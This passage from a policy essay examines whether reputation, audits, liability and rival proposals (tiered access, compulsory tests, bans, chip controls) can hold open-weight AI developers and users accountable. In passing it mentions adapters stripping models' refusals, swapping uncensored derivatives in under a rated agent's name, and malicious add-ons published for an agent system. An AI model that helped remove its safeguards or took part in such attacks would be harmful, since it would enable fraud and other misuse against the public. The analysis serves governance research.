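A developer can ignore a voluntary body it never joined, but customers can still refuse to deal with the developer. Loi and Spielkamp count this as a sanction because they interpret the term broadly enough to include moral blame and lost business. Such a sanction doesn't require a statute, and it can affect a company on another continent.

A *reputation layer* is a record of past conduct, tied to a lasting identity, that others consult before dealing with its holder. A hospital choosing between two inference providers would benefit if the record showed which of them had secretly compressed a model.

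Popularity differs from reputation because it measures only attention. People and scripts have downloaded Qwen models 942 million times, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully Alibaba tested them. A certificate records that its holder met a standard when an examiner checked. Like an audit report, it can contribute to a reputation, but it doesn't cover the holder's later conduct. Publicity spreads news of one event, which buyers may have forgotten by the time they choose a supplier.

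### When a good name keeps a company honest

Suppose a company can cheat once for a gain of g, after which its customers find out and its reputation becomes worthless. Let v be the extra profit that a good reputation brings in each period. The discount factor, d, is what a dollar due one period from now is worth today. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the company may not survive to collect it.

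The future profits from the good name are worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which adds up to v × d/(1 − d). Honest conduct therefore pays when

g < v × d/(1 − d).

Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives an equivalent condition for a seller who spends e to make a product that buyers value at $1. Cheating saves e, and a good reputation is worth 1 − e per period, so the condition simplifies to d > e.

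The developer in the earlier example could gain $3 million by skipping a worst-case test, and might earn $1 million a year from its reputation. If d is 0.9, then d/(1 − d) is 9, so the reputation is worth $9 million and the developer runs the test. If d is 0.5, perhaps because the company expects to run out of money soon, the reputation is worth only $1 million and the developer skips the test. The developer breaks even when d is 0.75.

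This assumes that customers always find out. If they discovered the skipped test only one time in four, the expected loss with d = 0.9 would fall to $2.25 million, and cheating would be profitable.

Even careful companies have failures, so customers who permanently abandoned a supplier after one failure would soon run out of suppliers. Cabral considers boycotts that end after a fixed time. Suppose a working product is worth $1 and costs 50 cents to make, one in ten carefully made products fails anyway, and the seller's discount factor d is 0.9. A boycott of one period after each failure is too short to keep the seller honest, but two periods are enough. A reputation system should therefore give failures less weight as they age, which also gives a developer a reason to improve after a bad result.

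### What a free new name does

The condition fails if someone who cheats can start again under another name. Suppose the anonymous adapter who gains $2,000 by uploading forbidden models also earns $500 a month in donations through his reputation, with a monthly d of 0.9. If he could never change his name, cheating would risk future donations worth $4,500, so he would follow the rules. If he can open a new account that donors trust just as much, he loses nothing by cheating, however valuable a reputation is.

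Cabral shows that a new name has to cost more than the gain from cheating divided by d, since the cheat pays for it one period later. For this adapter, that is about $2,220, which no platform could reasonably charge a hobbyist. A delay could have the same effect. If donors ignored every new account for six months, he would lose donations worth about $2,110 today and would slightly prefer to behave. A five-month delay would cost him only about $1,840, which is too little to deter him.

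*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how much a community loses through such suspicion. Strangers meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other person loses 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. When nobody can change names, nearly everyone can cooperate. When new names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than making newcomers accept bad treatment from established members. If newcomers replace one player in ten each round, the average gain falls from 1 to about 0.95.

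That loss falls first on newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies that began checking its members after a teenage girl had posed as a mother. The suspicion put off some genuine parents. The equivalent on a hosting platform would be to keep new accounts out of search results until they had a record. This would make a student's first upload harder to find but might not stop an attacker as patient as the one behind the xz back door.

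An entry fee avoids some of the suspicion, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also excludes poor people who would have behaved well. Friedman and Resnick prefer pseudonyms that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, like someone signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. An adapter could then stay anonymous behind one pseudonym but could not start again under a new one. This probably suits hosting platforms best because it preserves privacy, though somebody still has to check identities, and a cheat could borrow a friend's.

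### Postcards on eBay

eBay gives sellers a public score based on buyers' ratings. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured what a good score was worth by having one postcard dealer sell under different names. His usual account had a net score above 2,000, and he opened seven new accounts with no ratings. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots of old postcards and offered one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The researchers analysed 198 pairs.

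The established account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more on average, or about $1.20 on a typical lot. Since the same man packed and mailed everything, better goods or service can't explain the difference.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 19%. Some of the premium may also have come from previous customers who recognised the dealer's usual name. Previous customers accounted for 24% of bidder-lot pairs on his established account, compared with 11% on the new ones.

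A second experiment, with 35 pairs, compared new accounts that had only positive ratings with new accounts that also had one or two negative ones. The negative ratings made no measurable difference. The sample was small, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score on the sale page and never opened the detailed ratings. They cite another study in which the share of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay displayed it more prominently in 2003.

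For AI models, this suggests that a record of bad conduct has to appear where people choose a model. A critical audit on a government website may have little effect on someone who goes straight to a download page.

### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub users can give a software project a star, and people often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Some sellers offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods.

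The researchers found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub, just under 2% of the total. From large bursts of these stars, they identified 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. When they checked, 90% of these projects were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, which supports the method. It would still be unfair to punish a project on this evidence alone, because even if 99% of the identifications were correct, about 180 projects would be falsely accused.

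The use of fake stars grew quickly in 2024. In July, one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Many of the deleted projects seem to have been malware posing as pirated software or game cheats. Among the surviving projects that were classified, AI was the second most common category after spam and malware, at about 17%.

Fake stars did little for projects that wanted a lasting audience. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a small decline. The association was roughly five times as large for real stars. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may also run worse projects.

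However, a short boost is enough for someone spreading malware. About 84% of the projects with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days. Their owners have a very low d in the reputation condition, so a later loss of attention does not deter them.

### Scores for AI companies

Large AI developers have lasting names, and several organisations publish scores for them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as its main sources of training data or how often it enforces its use policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

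The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, instead has a panel of experts give companies letter grades for their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The table shows both sets of results from December 2025 for developers that publish weights.

| Developer | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | – |
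| DeepSeek | 32 | D |
| Meta | About 31 | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− |
| Z.ai | – | D |

The five companies whose leading models had open weights averaged about 50 on the Transparency Index, compared with about 35 for the other eight. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to about 39. The developers whose models spread most widely are among the less transparent. Popularity and documentation were also almost unrelated among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined.

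The fall in the average since 2024 overstates the change in companies' conduct, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many of the questions and made several harder. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Whether a low score changes anything

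The rise in Transparency Index scores between its first two editions is the best sign that a score can change how companies behave. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit their own reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions, and some set up internal procedures for answering them. AI21 Labs scored 25 in 2023, and about half of its points the following year came from new disclosures.

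Later results are less encouraging. Meta had the highest score in 2023, but its score halved between 2024 and 2025. Mistral lost more than two thirds of its points. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% (7 of the 23 contacted). The researchers still scored six companies that refused, using public information, but the refusals made their work harder.

DeepSeek and Z.ai both rose from F to D on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index between July and December 2025. They may have responded to the earlier grades, but they could also have improved for other reasons, or scored higher because the institute had more information about them.

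Wan and colleagues note that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored finished in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* likewise attributes the differences between companies mainly to each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. If a reputation for openness mattered greatly to customers, more companies would probably compete for it.

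The Transparency Index also provides only part of what a reputation system needs. It scores companies on what they disclose, so a company can earn a point for describing a risk evaluation that found serious problems. That makes sense for a transparency index, but a buyer who wants to know how the company behaved must read the disclosures as well as the score.

### Likes, downloads and ratings for agents

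The hosting platform Hugging Face ranks models by likes, downloads and recent popularity. People can easily check these figures before they choose a model, which the eBay experiment suggests is important, but the figures contain almost no information about conduct. If one person can open many accounts, they can also inflate a model's likes, as they can with GitHub stars.

A reputation encourages only the conduct that its audience values, which can include conduct that a platform forbids. For example, a developer who reliably removes every refusal from new models may attract a large following for doing so, and then has a reputation to protect among people who want uncensored models.

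Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, are building registries in which agents can look one another up. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients and the results of independent checks. A company could use these to reject an agent with a record of failed or dishonest work.

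A registry of this kind is especially vulnerable to disposable identities, because software can create thousands of them and have them praise one another. An agent can also keep its identity while changing models. Its owner can earn good ratings with a careful model and then replace it with an uncensored derivative under the same name, so that the ratings describe a model the agent no longer uses. Tying each rating to a hash of the weights would help, but only if clients could verify which weights the agent was running.

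Ruan reviews protocols for agents, including ERC-8004, and concludes that developers have built technical infrastructure with almost no active governance. The review covers which institutions exist and doesn't measure whether ratings make agents behave better. It also describes an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, in which people published 1,184 malicious add-ons. Any rating system for agents would have to work in that environment, so designers should test it against people trying to cheat before anyone relies on it.

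### Who has a name to lose

The actors in an open-weight chain have very different amounts at stake:

| Actor | What a bad record could cost | How hard it is to start again |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Customers, staff and investors | Very hard, because its name is widely known |
| Inference provider | Contracts, especially with businesses | Possible under a new company name, but it loses its customers |
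| Pseudonymous adapter | Followers and donations | Easy with a throwaway account, slow with an established one |
| Criminal user | Almost nothing, since he hides his name | Free |

Reputation therefore has the most effect on actors that a court or regulator could also find. It is a useful additional sanction against a foreign developer that is easy to identify but hard to fine. It adds much less against someone who adapts a model under a pseudonym, and hardly anything against a criminal.

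In the pension case, the developer might lose business if newspapers connected its model with the fraud. But some of the small company's subscribers chose it because its model never refuses, so news that it kept no logs and asked no questions might attract more of them. A bad reputation would hurt it mainly through other businesses, such as its compute provider or payment processor.

A developer that gives weights away also has fewer sales to lose than one that sells access to a hosted model. Alibaba and Z.ai release weights but also sell hosted services, which gives customers some influence over them. Volunteers who publish a model for prestige have no customers to lose, though they may care about their standing with other researchers.

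### Whether buyers care

One objection to relying on reputation as a sanction is that people choose models for price and performance. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *When Models Meet Users*. They read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face and labelled the topics in each. Of 781 mentions, 397 concerned usability, such as gaining access to a model or getting it to run. Only four concerned bias and moderation.

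Most of these threads are requests for help or comments from people who had already chosen a model, so they are weak evidence about how people choose. The researchers also excluded models whose discussions were largely political argument, which may have removed some complaints about bias. Even so, if users regularly used these pages to hold developers to account for their conduct, there would probably be more than four mentions.

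Large buyers can change this through procurement rules. A government department or hospital group could refuse to buy any product built on a model whose developer had hidden a serious fault or refused an independent test. In the earlier example, the developer with a d of 0.5 skipped the test because its reputation was worth only $1 million. If a good record also gave it access to public contracts worth $3 million a year in profit, v would rise to $4 million. That is more than the $3 million gain from cheating, so the developer would run the test.

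The Transparency Index provides some support for this. Its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. But such companies could also be more open for other reasons.

Procurement rules create a reputational incentive only if they depend on conduct. A ban on every Chinese model, like the chip rule, treats careful and careless developers the same. A better rule would state what record a developer needs, and let rejected developers contest errors and qualify again after correcting a fault. The rule should also apply to companies that build products on free models. Otherwise a supplier could avoid it by downloading a rejected developer's weights and selling a product built on them under its own name.

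## Whether the mechanisms work together, and the rival proposals

Each mechanism has serious weaknesses on its own, so the fourth premise, that other institutions must supply what publication does not, depends heavily on what the mechanisms can do together.

### How audits, switching and penalties combine

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model part of this problem mathematically. A vendor supplies an AI system to a deployer. The vendor chooses how much to reduce the risk of harm (mitigation) and how easy to make the system to audit. The deployer then chooses how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs and the regulator has evidence, the vendor pays:

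expected penalty = penalty × probability of harm × (chance of evidence + independent audit).

The chance of evidence depends on the vendor's openness to audit and the deployer's monitoring. "Independent audit" is a score for scrutiny that the vendor can't control. It can raise the bracketed total above 1, so the total is an index rather than a probability.

The last variable is the switching cost, s, which measures how hard it is for the deployer to leave. A deployer that can't leave has little use for evidence. In the worked example, evidence lets the deployer recover 1/(1 + s) of its loss, which is a tenth when s is 9 and half when s is 1. If the vendor does nothing, the probability of harm is 0.60.

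| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit, costly switching | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching alone | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Both reforms | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

These figures come from a model whose inputs Burnat and Davidson chose for illustration and did not estimate from data, so the zero in the last row is not a forecast.

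In all three settings, the vendor makes its system just auditable enough to meet its customers' purchasing rules, because more openness costs money and exposes the vendor to penalties. The vendor can therefore complete the required paperwork while doing too little about harm, which Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

The table leaves out the case of audits without easier switching. The same equations show that an audit score of about 0.42 would eliminate harm at any switching cost, so easier switching adds nothing to a strong audit in this example. Even a score of 0.2 would cut expected harm to about 0.19 with the switching cost still at 9. Audits and easier switching can therefore partly replace each other. The formula multiplies penalties by evidence, so neither can replace the other. With no penalty and no other pressure on the vendor, harm stays at 0.60 however good the audit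 is.

Easier switching is only a partial stand-in for open weights. A deployer that holds the weights can change inference providers or run inference itself, which lowers its switching cost. But open weights also let other people undo the vendor's mitigation. If an adapter removed all of it, the probability of harm would return to 0.60 even after both reforms. The model also leaves out deliberate misuse and assumes the deployer suffers when something goes wrong. But the small company in the pension case loses nothing when its customer defrauds someone, so it has no reason to monitor him.

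Mechanisms can also undermine one another. A company that fears lawsuits may report fewer incidents to a voluntary scheme such as SAFE, and an inference provider may decide it is safer not to keep logs. A legal duty to report incidents or keep logs would remove that choice, so liability probably works better with such a duty.

### The pension fraud from beginning to end

Suppose that each mechanism works about as well as the evidence suggests it can. The developer runs a worst-case test and an outside laboratory repeats it. Both tests find that the model writes persuasive letters, as other published models do, and the developer publishes the weights. The adapter removes the refusals and uploads the derivative. A comparison of weights identifies the parent model, and a moderator deletes the file and bans the account. But the small company already has a copy, so the customer can still subscribe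 and write his letters.

Some of the pensioners then complain to the police, who follow the bank transfers and billing records to the customer, and a court convicts him. The company can't say what he wrote, and its compute provider ends the rental after the bad publicity. A regulator asks the developer about its tests and gets an answer, but nobody finds the adapter.

| Actor | Information | Judgement | Consequence |
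|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model card, audit, outside tests of the weights | Regulator | Fine if it broke a duty; lost contracts |
| Adapter | Weight comparison shows the change; *empty* on who made it | Platform's moderators | Account ban; otherwise *empty* |
| Hosting platform | Its records of uploads and removals | Payment companies, its owner | Lost income |
| Inference provider (the small company) | Billing records; *empty* on what customers wrote | *Empty*, unless a law required it to check customers or keep logs | Loss of its servers or payment services |
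| Customer who subscribes | Bank transfers, billing records | Criminal court | Criminal punishment |
| Customer who runs the model at home and collects through stolen accounts | *Empty* | *Empty* | *Empty* |

Only the subscribing customer is punished for the fraud itself, and the police catch him mainly with ordinary bank records and criminal law. The institutions designed for AI apply mostly to the developer, who contributed least to this harm. Legislators could fill the inference provider's empty cells by requiring providers to verify customers and keep logs for a limited time. They could fill the bottom row only by monitoring what people do on their own computers.

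The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that other institutions can replace all the accountability lost when weights are published. They can replace much of it for companies that can be identified and have assets. The conclusion also needs two further premises: that this partial accountability prevents or repairs enough harm to matter, and that it is better than the alternatives.

### Withholding the most capable weights

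Those who favor withholding weights doubt that any institution could later make up for the release of a truly dangerous model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could stay open. Above a danger threshold, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could work in a *sandbox*, where they use a model without receiving its weights. The paper accepts that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier.

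Toh and Jain would take release decisions away from developers. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety combined. The highest of the four ratings would set the tier, so a fairly weak model that acts for long periods without supervision could be placed in tier 3. Anyone could download a tier 1 model anonymously. Tier 2 users would have to provide more identification for more capable models, and tier 3 weights would not be public.

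Both proposals assume that evaluators can recognise a dangerous model before release and that enough developers will obey. The second assumption is weaker. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its hosted model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks, though these don't measure that risk. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, but they expect tiers to slow the spread of the most capable models and make it more expensive.

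Even a delay of a few months would give software companies time to repair flaws, but it would help much less against a biological weapon if the defence takes years to build. Tiers would not protect the pensioners, since a tier 1 model can write a convincing letter.

### Compulsory tests

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says his company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. NTIA had already recommended in 2024 that the US government decide which models need testing before publication. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market conditional on passing such tests.

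The effect of a testing rule depends on its pass mark. If a dangerous model can pass by refusing harmful requests, the test is nearly worthless for open weights. If the model must stay safe after an adapter has attacked it, then with current safeguards few highly capable models could pass, and the rule would work like a ban on publishing them. Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Anthropic sells hosted models and has published no weights, so it would gain from strict rules, but that doesn't make the case for testing wrong.

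Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because a biological attack would threaten China too. Without that cooperation, a condition on market access would bind companies that sell a model in the United States but not people who download its weights.

### What a ban would involve

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on whether the ban is based on where a model comes from or what it can do.

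American officials have considered two legal routes to banning models by country of origin, according to SiliconANGLE. The Commerce Department could add Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, or the Treasury could sanction them. SiliconANGLE writes that a listing would effectively stop American companies from using the models without a licence, but Zhipu's listing has not had that effect. Sanctions that forbid dealings with a laboratory might deter banks and cloud companies, which have lawyers and would have a lot to lose by violating sanctions.

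CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, bases its case for restrictions partly on CAISI's tests. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. This is a good reason for businesses to be careful about using DeepSeek, but a weaker one for banning open weights by country of origin, because adapters can remove an American model's refusals too. Amodei adds that legitimate American businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model, so forbidding them to use it would not reduce misuse.

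A ban based on capability would fit the danger better. In July 2026 the newsletter Interconnects described a ban or indefinite delay for open-weight models above some level of capability as the most likely American measure, and called any such ban a big mistake. Officials could enforce a ban against an American developer before release, subject to the First Amendment objections. They would have little power over a Chinese developer and almost none over copies already in circulation.

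The loss of sovereignty would fall largely on other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for advanced AI. For most of the rest, a published model is the most realistic way to run AI under their own control. But the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels institute behind *Beyond the Binary*, warns that Europeans who uncritically adopt Chinese models exchange one dependency for another. China could also stop the supply. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses draft export controls that Beijing announced in autumn 2026, which may signal a move away from openness.

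### Legal protection in exchange for publication

Some Americans want more open-weight models published, subject to conditions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would make safer American open-weight models a national priority. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving this protection only to laboratories that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

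The proposal assumes that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular, and that laboratories value the protection enough to accept the terms. A laboratory that broke its promise could presumably lose the protection, which would give the public leverage that most voluntary schemes lack.

The main difficulty is that the conditions apply before publication, while the gap in accountability appears afterwards. An independent evaluator could reject a dangerous model, but nobody would gain power over the people who adapt an approved one. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a doubtful model on time. A laboratory that preferred to keep its weights private could decline the protection.

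### Controls built into chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governments should leave weights open and govern the hardware, because people can copy a file for nothing but can't copy a chip. Its main example is FlexHEG, a proposal to put a second processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing. The second processor would check how people use the chip and could enforce rules without revealing the model or the data. The paper suggests three rules to begin with:

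- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on approved installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips report to an oversight body at regular intervals and lose some of their abilities if they fail to.

An international agency, loosely modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would examine the records and investigate anomalies.

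The case for this approach is that restrictions on weights push people towards places with less oversight, but the evidence is indirect. The paper cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees used forbidden public AI tools, though this is weak evidence about open weights. The paper also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, which counts just as much against governing hardware.

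The proposed rules are also poorly suited to the problem. The first rule, like the EU compute thresholds that the paper criticises, would probably miss the small training runs that remove a model's refusals. The second could control the most capable models, but weights that run only on approved installations are no longer open in the usual sense. Older chips and laptops would remain outside all three rules for years. Existing protected environments mostly use ordinary processors, and in one test of DeepSeek models, graphics chips were on average 12 times as fast.

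If the controls did work, governments could abuse them. A state that can switch off chips remotely could use that power against research or businesses it dislikes, and even its allies might refuse to buy the chips. The paper proposes requiring several parties to authorise any restriction, keeping public records and letting the rules expire unless renewed. These are sensible protections, but they depend on cooperation between governments that don't trust each other.

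### Duties on users and deployers

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights but admits that developers cannot control them after release. It opposes prohibition and asks for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". More than 230 companies and organisations had signed the letter when Buytaert wrote about it. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta and many cloud companies, which profit when people run open models, as well as Google and OpenAI.

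The letter doesn't propose duties for people who use models, but a signatory could easily add them. Under this approach, which the Atlantic Council summarises as "regulate conduct, not code", governments would leave developers free to publish and hold users, deployers and perhaps inference providers responsible for what they do. Supporters can argue that harm comes from conduct such as fraud, and that a rule against fraud doesn't restrict a hospital using the same model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries.

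This approach suits the pension case better than any of the others, because a duty on inference providers would fill the most useful of the empty cells. It is weakest where one misuse could be catastrophic. By the time anyone has shown that a published model helps people make a pandemic virus, punishing the user would be too late and may be impossible.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

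Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could study further: whether restrictions reduce misuse or merely move it, how quickly foreign developers match a withheld model, and whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. On the last question, the industry letter argues that open models strengthen defence, Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and Thinking Machines regards the balance as uncertain. Amodei wants pre-release tests to answer the question. They can answer only part of it, because they can measure how well a model finds software flaws but not how quickly hospitals will install the repairs.

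Who should bear the burden of proof is mostly a question of values. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before publication, while the letter calls for evidence of harm before restrictions. Suppose both sides agree that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and would otherwise bring benefits worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so someone who compares averages would publish. Someone might instead give the disaster three times the weight, because it is irreversible and would hurt people who never accepted the risk, and decide against publishing. Further tests might change the estimate of 1 in 1,000, but they couldn't settle how much weight the disaster deserves.

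The dispute over power involves both facts and values. Buytaert asks whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. Toh and Jain accept that their tiers would concentrate power somewhat, and try to limit this by giving approved researchers access. Economists could estimate how much market power a rule would create, but a country without large models of its own would still have to decide how much risk of misuse to accept to avoid depending on a foreign company.
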